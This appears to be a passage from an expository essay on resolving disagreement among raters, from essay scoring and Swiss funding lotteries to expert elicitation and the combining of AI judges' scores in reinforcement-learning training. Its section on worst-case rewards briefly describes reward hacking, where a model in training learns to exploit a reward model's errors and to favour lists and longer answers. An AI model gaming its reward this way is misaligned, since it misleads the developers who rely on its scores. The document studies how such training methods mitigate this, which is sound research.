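One of Hill's measures did seem to improve. The teams' totals were within two points of each other for 68% of essays with third scores, compared with 56% without them. But the rule for using third scores made almost every total an even number. When Hill rounded the other totals up to even numbers too, 64% of them were within two points, so most of the improvement came from the rounding.

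*The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability* (Johnson, 2000) compared four common ways of resolving split scores and found that some may artificially inflate the agreement between raters. Suppose two raters give an essay 5 and 8, and a third gives it 7. If the agency discards the 5, the remaining scores differ by only one point, so the raters look more consistent even though their scoring has not improved.

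Johnson also found that the choice of method may affect how many essays pass. Hill's results for single essays show how large this effect can be.

| An essay passes if | Failed by both teams | Passed by one team only |
|---|---|---|
| both scorers pass it | 33% | 18% |
| either scorer passes it | 18% | 14% |
| a third scorer passes it, when the first two split | 26% | 13% |

The strictest of these rules fails almost twice as many essays as the most lenient one. Adding a third scorer to settle disagreements produces a failure rate between the two, but that doesn't show the rate is right. Before choosing a rule, an agency has to decide whether it is worse to pass a weak essay or to fail a good one.

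Two radiologists who disagree about a mammogram may not need to settle their disagreement before deciding whether to recall the patient. Suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. Recalling a patient is then better whenever her probability of cancer is above 1/21, or about 5%. If one radiologist puts it at 10% and the other at 60%, both estimates are above that threshold, so a third opinion that falls between them can't change the decision.

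Basing the result on three essays instead of one did reduce disagreement in Hill, to 8–9% of students. The choice among five rules for third scores made little difference, with the number of students who got different results from the two teams ranging only from 146 to 150. Three essays also take three times as many readings as one, which makes them a labor-intensive substitute for a third scorer.

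*When raters disagree, then what* (2002) examines whether a third-rating procedure in the Test of Spoken English identified all the anomalous ratings. Such a procedure can't catch an error that both raters share, since nothing prompts a third rating when they agree.

### Drawing lots

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), which funds research in all disciplines, lets evaluators draw lots when proposals are too close to separate. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, it tried this for postdoctoral fellowships between 2018 and 2020, and has allowed it in all its funding schemes since 2021. Only proposals very close to the funding line, where the money runs out, are eligible.

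Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, propose a method for deciding which proposals those are. Members of a panel score each proposal from 1 to 6, and a statistical model separates the quality of the proposal from the strictness of each panel member and from noise. The model then gives each proposal an expected rank:

1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other one is better

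If a proposal has a 50% chance of being worse than one rival and a 10% chance of being worse than another, its expected rank among the three is 1.6. The method also calculates a range that has a 50% chance of containing the proposal's true rank. Proposals whose range is entirely above the funding line are funded, those whose range is entirely below it are rejected, and those whose range overlaps it go into the lottery.

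Heyard and colleagues applied the method to scores from the SNSF's February 2020 fellowship call to see what it would have recommended. These are the results for the proposals the panels discussed.

| Panel | Discussed | Could be funded | Funded without a lottery | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 11 | 4 | 4 | none |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | 8 | none |
| Medicine | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 of 4 |
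| Science and engineering | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 of 4 |

For the social sciences, one version of the analysis recommended drawing lots between the seventh and eighth proposals, while another recommended funding the seventh outright. Small changes in the model can therefore determine which proposals enter a lottery.

The method combines averaging with suspending judgment. It uses the panel's scores as estimates where they separate the proposals, and leaves the proposals unranked where they don't. Its ranges generally narrow as panel members are added, unlike the range between the lowest and highest verdicts. But they may not narrow quickly enough to matter, since Heyard and colleagues cite an estimate that reliably detecting small differences would take 100 or more reviewers.

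They also tested the ranking in a simulation with 10 panel members, 50 proposals and known true ranks. Over 500 repetitions, the mean squared error was 4.31 with simple averages and 3.72 with their recommended model, so the typical error fell from about 2.1 places to 1.9. This suggests that the model improves modestly on simple averages, but the simulation didn't test the lottery.

If the model is right, funding the sixth- and seventh-ranked proposals is at least slightly better on average than drawing two by lot from the sixth to the ninth. The argument for a lottery is that this difference is small and the usual alternative is a long discussion, which takes time and may introduce bias. Heyard and colleagues cite a study in which two Finnish panels assessed the same proposals. After discussion, the panels' agreement had a kappa of only 0.23, the same as using the mean of the external reviewers'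 scores, so discussion had not made the results more consistent.

The size of the lottery is partly a political choice. Heyard and colleagues use 50% ranges because lotteries are controversial and wider ranges would put more proposals into the draw. According to the University of Zurich, the SNSF began combining Bayesian ranking with a lottery in 2022.

### Expert disagreement and precaution

Governments often need probabilities for events with little data, and analysts obtain them by questioning experts, a method called expert elicitation. When the experts disagree, analysts must decide whether to combine the experts' judgments or report them separately.

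Combining experts' forecasts can lead to bad decisions when the experts have different theories of how something works. Suppose two experts model the melting of ice sheets differently, and one forecasts a sea-level rise of 0.3 metres while the other forecasts 1.1. Neither expert supports the average, 0.7 metres, just as neither diner supported the $44 share of the restaurant bill. A sea wall built for that average would be needlessly high if the first expert is right and too low if the second is.

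Averaging the experts' credences avoids this, but analysts then need a probability for each theory, and the number of experts who accept a theory is a poor guide if many of them had the same teachers. It is safer to work out the best decision under each expert's credences first. If they all favor the same wall, the credences don't need to be combined. Otherwise, the government at least knows which disagreement matters.

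The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks policymakers shouldn't combine experts' probabilities at all, because the combined figure may look much more precise than it is. He interprets the precautionary principle, which tells policymakers to guard against harm even when the science is uncertain, as a rule about what to believe. Part of that rule is to consider all expert views, not just the most prominent. Policymakers must believe a claim if every expert believes it, may believe it if only some do, and must not believe it if none does.

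Elkin replies that this is an objection to averaging, not to probabilities. Suppose one medical expert has a credence of 0.3 that a treatment reduces symptoms and an equally reliable one has 0.9. The average of 0.6 suggests that the evidence favours the treatment. Elkin would instead have policymakers adopt the set containing both credences, which represents both experts without overstating the evidence. He adds that Peterson's own rule lets policymakers believe whatever the most influential experts believe, even if others disagree, and so conflicts with the requirement to consider everyone's views. The two conflict only if considering a view means more than listening to it before rejecting it. But Elkin is right that a set of credences gives policymakers more information than either an average or a list of who believes what.

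Elkin doesn't settle how policymakers should act while judgment is suspended, but he suggests two cautious rules. The first permits an option only if it is best according to every expert. This works when the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision, but otherwise it permits nothing. The second, worst-case choice, always gives an answer, but that answer can depend on how policymakers describe the consequences.

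Suppose an effective treatment does as much good as an ineffective one does harm. Policymakers could count a cure as a gain of 1 or a missed cure as a loss of 1.

| | If effective | If ineffective | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Counting a cure as a gain* | | | |
| Treat | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Counting a missed cure as a loss* | | | |
| Treat | 0 | −1 | −0.7 |
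| Don't treat | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |

In both descriptions, treating is better by 1 if the treatment works and worse by 1 if it doesn't. Yet policymakers using worst-case choice would withhold the treatment in the first and give it in the second. They therefore have to decide what counts as a loss before they can tell which option is cautious. Someone who acts on the average credence of 0.6 would give the treatment in both.

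## What happened when AI judges' disagreements were averaged or set aside?

Developers use AI judges to train models as well as to grade them. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the model in training writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge scores each one. The developer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, while an answer at the average has no effect. Because only differences within the group matter, a judge that scores every answer one point higher has the same effect on training.

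In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare averaging two judges' scores with setting disputed answers aside. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model with four billion parameters, on medical questions and separately on science questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the judges rated how well each answer met that question's rubric. The medical test was 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and the science test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions.

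Their rule sets an answer aside if the judges' ratings differ by more than a certain share of the scale. On HealthBench this share was 30%, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A disputed answer gets the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group.

| Ratings | Average | Compared with the group | Reward with dropping | Compared with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | +1.25 | 5 | +1 |
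| 4 and 4 | 4 | +0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 | −0.75 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | −0.75 | 3 | −1 |

Averaging treats the disputed answer the same as the one both judges found mediocre. If the judge who gave the disputed answer a 5 is right, training discourages one of the two best answers, and if the other judge is right, training discourages the worst answer too little. Dropping the disputed answer avoids both mistakes, but the model learns nothing from it. Dropping it also raises the group's average from 3.75 to 4, so the answer with two 4s no longer scores above average.

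Liu and colleagues also tried weighting each judge by its confidence. An AI judge assigns a probability to every possible rating. They used these probabilities to calculate the judge's expected rating and variance, then gave it a weight of 1/(1 + variance). If one judge assigns equal probability to 3 and 5 and none to other ratings, its expected rating is 4, its variance is 1 and its weight is ½. If the other assigns all its probability to 5, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. The combined rating is then (½ × 4 + 1 × 5)/1.5 = 4.67, compared with a plain average of 4.5.

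These are the HealthBench scores after training. The model scored 0.257 before it.

| Judges that supplied the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged with dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence with dropping | 0.364 |

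Training on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores produced a worse model than training on DeepSeek's scores alone. This doesn't conflict with the accuracy argument for averaging, which doesn't imply that the average will beat the better judge and isn't directly about how well a model learns from the scores. Dropping answers because the judges disagreed then raised the result from 0.307 to 0.347, although the rule removed only about 5% of the answers.

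### How strong is the evidence for dropping?

The gain is surprisingly large for so few answers, and the results for other thresholds make it look less reliable. Liu and colleagues trained models with several thresholds for Gemini and DeepSeek, then tested them on 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts.

| Share of answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
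| 14% | 0.251 |

The score fell by 0.041 when the rule removed the most disputed 2% of answers, then rose by 0.057 when it removed 5%. If disputed answers harm training, removing 2% should have helped a little or made no difference. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.02, but this covers only the choice of test prompts, not the variation between repeated training runs. That variation may be as large as the effect of removing disputed answers.

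The 30% threshold was the best of those tried on these prompts, which are part of the benchmark used for the main results. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues made a more careful check, selecting the threshold on half the prompts and testing the model on the other half. The model scored 0.365 on the first half and 0.362 on the second. This shows that the trained model does about as well on new prompts, but it doesn't show that a second training run with the same threshold would produce an equally good model.

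Other comparisons also make the result less clear:

- With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, a plain average with dropping scored only 0.295, well below either judge alone.
- When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and the second judge served only to identify disputed answers, the score was 0.342, hardly better than the 0.339 without dropping.
- GPT-4o-mini was a training judge and also graded the HealthBench answers. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, graded them instead, the best combined method still came first with 0.355. But the average of Gemini and DeepSeek with dropping scored 0.322, below the 0.332 for DeepSeek alone.
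- On GPQA Diamond, the best combined method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. Over five training runs, this difference was not statistically significant.

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.363 on GPQA Diamond, slightly above both Gemini (0.360) and DeepSeek (0.345), so averaging isn't always worse than using the better judge. Combining confidence weighting with dropping is promising, since it came first under both HealthBench graders. The evidence that dropping helps by itself is weak and comes entirely from one small model.

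### What the judges disagreed about

Liu and colleagues also looked at 25,600 answers from four further runs, in which GPT-4o-mini judged alongside a newer DeepSeek model. The rule dropped about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those, so the disagreement reflects a persistent difference in strictness rather than random noise. In one case, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer said that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

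If one judge is stricter than the other, the rule can drop answers even when the judges agree on how to rank them. Suppose one judge rates every answer exactly 1.5 points higher than the other. Averaging their ratings would train the model just as either judge's ratings alone would. But every gap exceeds 1.2 points, so the rule would drop all the answers and the model would learn nothing. Subtracting each judge's usual rating before comparing them would fix this. It wouldn't eliminate the gap of about 3 points in the bone marrow case, because GPT-4o-mini's leniency varied from answer to answer.

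In their discussion of ethics, Liu and colleagues warn that one judge sometimes catches a safety problem that the other misses. Suppose the answer rated 1 and 5 in the table of four answers recommends a harmful dose of a drug, and only the first judge notices. Averaging makes the model somewhat less likely to write that answer again, but dropping it leaves the probability unchanged. Dropping may sound cautious, but it is less cautious than averaging when the low rating is correct.

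The researchers tried storing the dropped answers and using them later in training. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this gave scores from 0.248 to 0.284, compared with 0.295 for the same kind of training without the stored answers.

### Why dropping a case is not the same as holding an interval

Dropping looks like suspending judgment, but it gives the disputed answer a precise reward. Let r be the reward of the answer with ratings of 1 and 5. The other three rewards add up to 12, so compared with the group the disputed answer gets

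r − (12 + r)/4 = ¾r − 3

Suspending judgment across the interval from 1 to 5 leaves open every result from −2.25 to +0.75. Dropping the disputed answer has the same effect as scoring it r = 4, which makes the result zero. That 4 depends only on the other answers' scores. If both judges had given those answers 3, 2 and 1, dropping the disputed answer would have had the same effect as scoring it 2, even though the dispute about it hadn't changed.

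The difference matters when the judges disagree about how bad an answer is. Suppose the ratings had been 1 and 3. The formula then gives −2.25 at one end of the interval and −0.75 at the other, so training should discourage the answer whichever judge is right. But the 2-point gap exceeds the threshold, so dropping leaves the answer neutral.

Training requires a single number for each answer, so a developer can't use an interval directly. The developer could instead adjust the model only when every value in the interval would push it in the same direction, and otherwise treat the answer as neutral. This would be closer to suspending judgment, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

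### Worst-case and penalised rewards

Earlier experiments combined reward models in ways that do use the lower end of the interval. They addressed overoptimization, also called reward hacking. During training, a model's scores keep rising, but past some point its answers get worse because it has learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine scores:

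- the average
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the average minus a penalty, which is a constant λ times the variance of the scores

For scores of 1 and 5, the average is 3, the worst case is 1, and the penalised reward with λ = ¼ is 3 − ¼ × 4 = 2. In the group of four answers, the disputed answer falls 2.25 points below the group's average under the worst case and 0.75 points below it under averaging. A single reward model that overrates an answer can raise the average but not the lowest score, so the worst case is too high only if every reward model overrates the answer.

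Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment to measure true quality. They trained five small reward models on its preferences, with 25% of the preferences reversed to imitate human disagreement. Then they sampled up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. As the number of answers grew, quality eventually fell with averaging but not with the other two rules. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

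*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached less favourable conclusions using human preference data. Averaging usually did as well or nearly as well as any other rule, and using the lowest score did worse overall. Cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on one summarization task, where the researchers compared the selected summaries with the original model's. What the ensemble members had in common mattered more than the choice of rule.

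| Source of the scores | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five that shared their initial training | 87.3% |
| Average of five with separate initial training | 90.0% |

Even the more varied reward models shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave lists and longer summaries high scores, so even the lowest score was too high.

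Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models to share a scale, which their training doesn't ensure. Developers train them on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which determine only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the comparison unchanged. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 12 and 10. The lowest scores are 1 and 2, so the second model's opposite preference has no effect. The averages, 6.5 and 6, reflect both models' preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore changed the training so that the scores would centre on zero.

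Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects the three rules:

reward = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who shifts weight toward the lower scores but is penalised for moving away from equal weights. A larger β increases this penalty. When β is very large, the weights stay equal and the formula gives the average, and as β approaches zero it gives the lowest score. The penalised reward with λ = 1/(2β) approximates this formula and matches it exactly when opinion about the true reward follows a normal distribution. For scores of 1 and 5, the two compare as follows.

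| β | Exact formula | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | −1.00 |

In the last row, the penalised reward is lower than either judge's score, which no weighting of the two judges could justify. With two judges, this happens whenever their scores differ by more than 2/λ. The exact formula always gives a result between the lowest score and the average, which for two judges is the lower half of the range between their scores. Hahami and colleagues present no experiments, and the formula doesn't determine how pessimistic a developer should be, but it shows that choosing any of the three rules also means choosing a level of pessimism.

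Worst-case reward, which gives each answer the lowest score from any judge, is the training version of maximin, but it is more pessimistic than applying maximin to the judges' ratings of the model as a whole. Suppose a model writes two kinds of answers equally often, and one judge rates them 1 and 5 while the other rates them 5 and 1. Both judges give the model an average of 3, so maximin over those averages is also 3. Worst-case reward gives it 1, which would be correct only if each judge were right about the kind of answer it rated lower and wrong about the other. When the same judge is almost always the harsher one, as with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, worst-case reward comes close to using that judge alone.

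A newer method takes the worst case across models that write answers, rather than across scores. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference data into separate parts and train a model on each. They then give every possible answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. The hypothetical example below combines two models this way, but leaves out a correction for each model's scale.

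| Answer | First model | Second model | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

Averaging makes Y the least likely answer, although it is the only one the models agree on. Taking each answer's lowest probability makes Y the most likely. To produce an answer, the method draws candidates from one model until it accepts one, which takes longer the more the models disagree. If they had no answer in common, it would never accept one. Barla and colleagues prove that the method resists overoptimization when there are finitely many possible prompts and answers, and they report that it outperformed the standard method on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

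### Picking the best of many answers

Errors that remain in the judges' average score do more harm when a developer uses that average to choose among many answers. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and their average scores differ only because of the judges' errors. The highest-scoring answer is then the one with the largest error in its favour, so its score overstates its quality even if the errors average to zero.

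Afrin and Shihab calculate how large this effect can be. Let K be the number of answers and v the variance of the average's error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance.

1. The winning score overstates the answer's quality by that answer's error, which is at most the largest of the K errors.
2. For any positive number t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all K answers.
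3. Under the assumption, each term in the sum has an expected value of at most e^(t²v/2), so the expected sum is at most K × e^(t²v/2).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2.
5. This is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

On average, the best available answer is better than the chosen one by at most twice this amount. If the judges overrate every answer to a prompt equally, the overstatement grows but the same answer wins. The table gives the limit on overstatement when each judge's error has a variance of 1.

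| Answers to choose from | One judge | Two judges, errors correlated at 0.5 | Two judges, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 2.04 | 1.67 |
| 256 | 3.33 | 2.88 | 2.35 |

Averaging two judges with unrelated errors gives the same upper limit for 256 answers as using one judge gives for 16. A developer can therefore search through more answers at the same risk, but a longer search gradually offsets this protection. The actual losses can be much smaller than these limits. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

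They also tested real judges on school mathematics problems, where answers can be checked exactly. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each rule for combining five judges selected one. For 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

| Rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Average | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

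The cautious rules beat the average by one problem, which could easily be chance. In a separate comparison, using all five judges together rather than any one alone increased correct choices slightly, by about 3 percentage points, and clearly reduced how far the winning scores overstated quality. These results gave good reason to average several judges, but no sign that worst-case or penalised scores chose better answers. Only about 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the test had little chance of detecting a modest difference between the rules.

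### Judges that abstain or pass a case on

An AI judge comparing two answers can decline to choose. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let a judge give a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that, with high probability, the judge's verdicts agree with the majority of human annotators at a rate the developer has chosen, such as 90%.

The procedure for finding the threshold starts with a very strict one and lowers it step by step, checking the judge's verdicts against a few hundred human-labelled comparisons. Because the error rate in this sample may understate the true rate, the procedure uses a plausible upper limit for the true rate and stops lowering the threshold before that limit exceeds 10%. For example, if the judge disagrees with humans on 16 of the 200 comparisons above some threshold, its error rate in the sample is 8%,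 but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, so that threshold would be too low.

The method also needs a good measure of confidence. The confidence an AI judge states, or the probability it gives its preferred verdict, is usually too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the same judge five times, each time with examples of a different human annotator's preferences, and average the probabilities it gives. If these simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to 1/2 and the judge abstains, so the average determines when to suspend judgment. On one benchmark, this roughly halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with humans.

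Jung and colleagues tested a system in which a stronger AI judge is used when a cheaper one abstains. They used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge pairs of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with humans. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different calibration samples.

| Method | Comparisons judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
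| GPT-4 judges when its own confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Three judges with calibrated thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The calibrated judges reliably reached the target, but left 44% of the comparisons without a verdict. On a set of chatbot conversations with a target of 80%, they judged 79% of the comparisons, and the two cheaper judges handled most of those. The guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the calibration sample, so it may fail during training, when the model's answers change as it learns to get higher scores.

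A developer who wants a verdict on every case still needs someone to decide the ones the last judge declines. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* used a human for this when building its benchmark. Six AI judges made 1,248 decisions about whether sources were relevant and supported the claims that cited them. They disagreed on 378, and a human settled those. Only one judge dissented in 44% of the disputes, and the judges split evenly in 12%. Individual judges matched the human verdict on between 38% and 85% of the disputed decisions about relevance.

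The human also reviewed the 870 unanimous decisions, which a system that passes on only disputed cases would skip.
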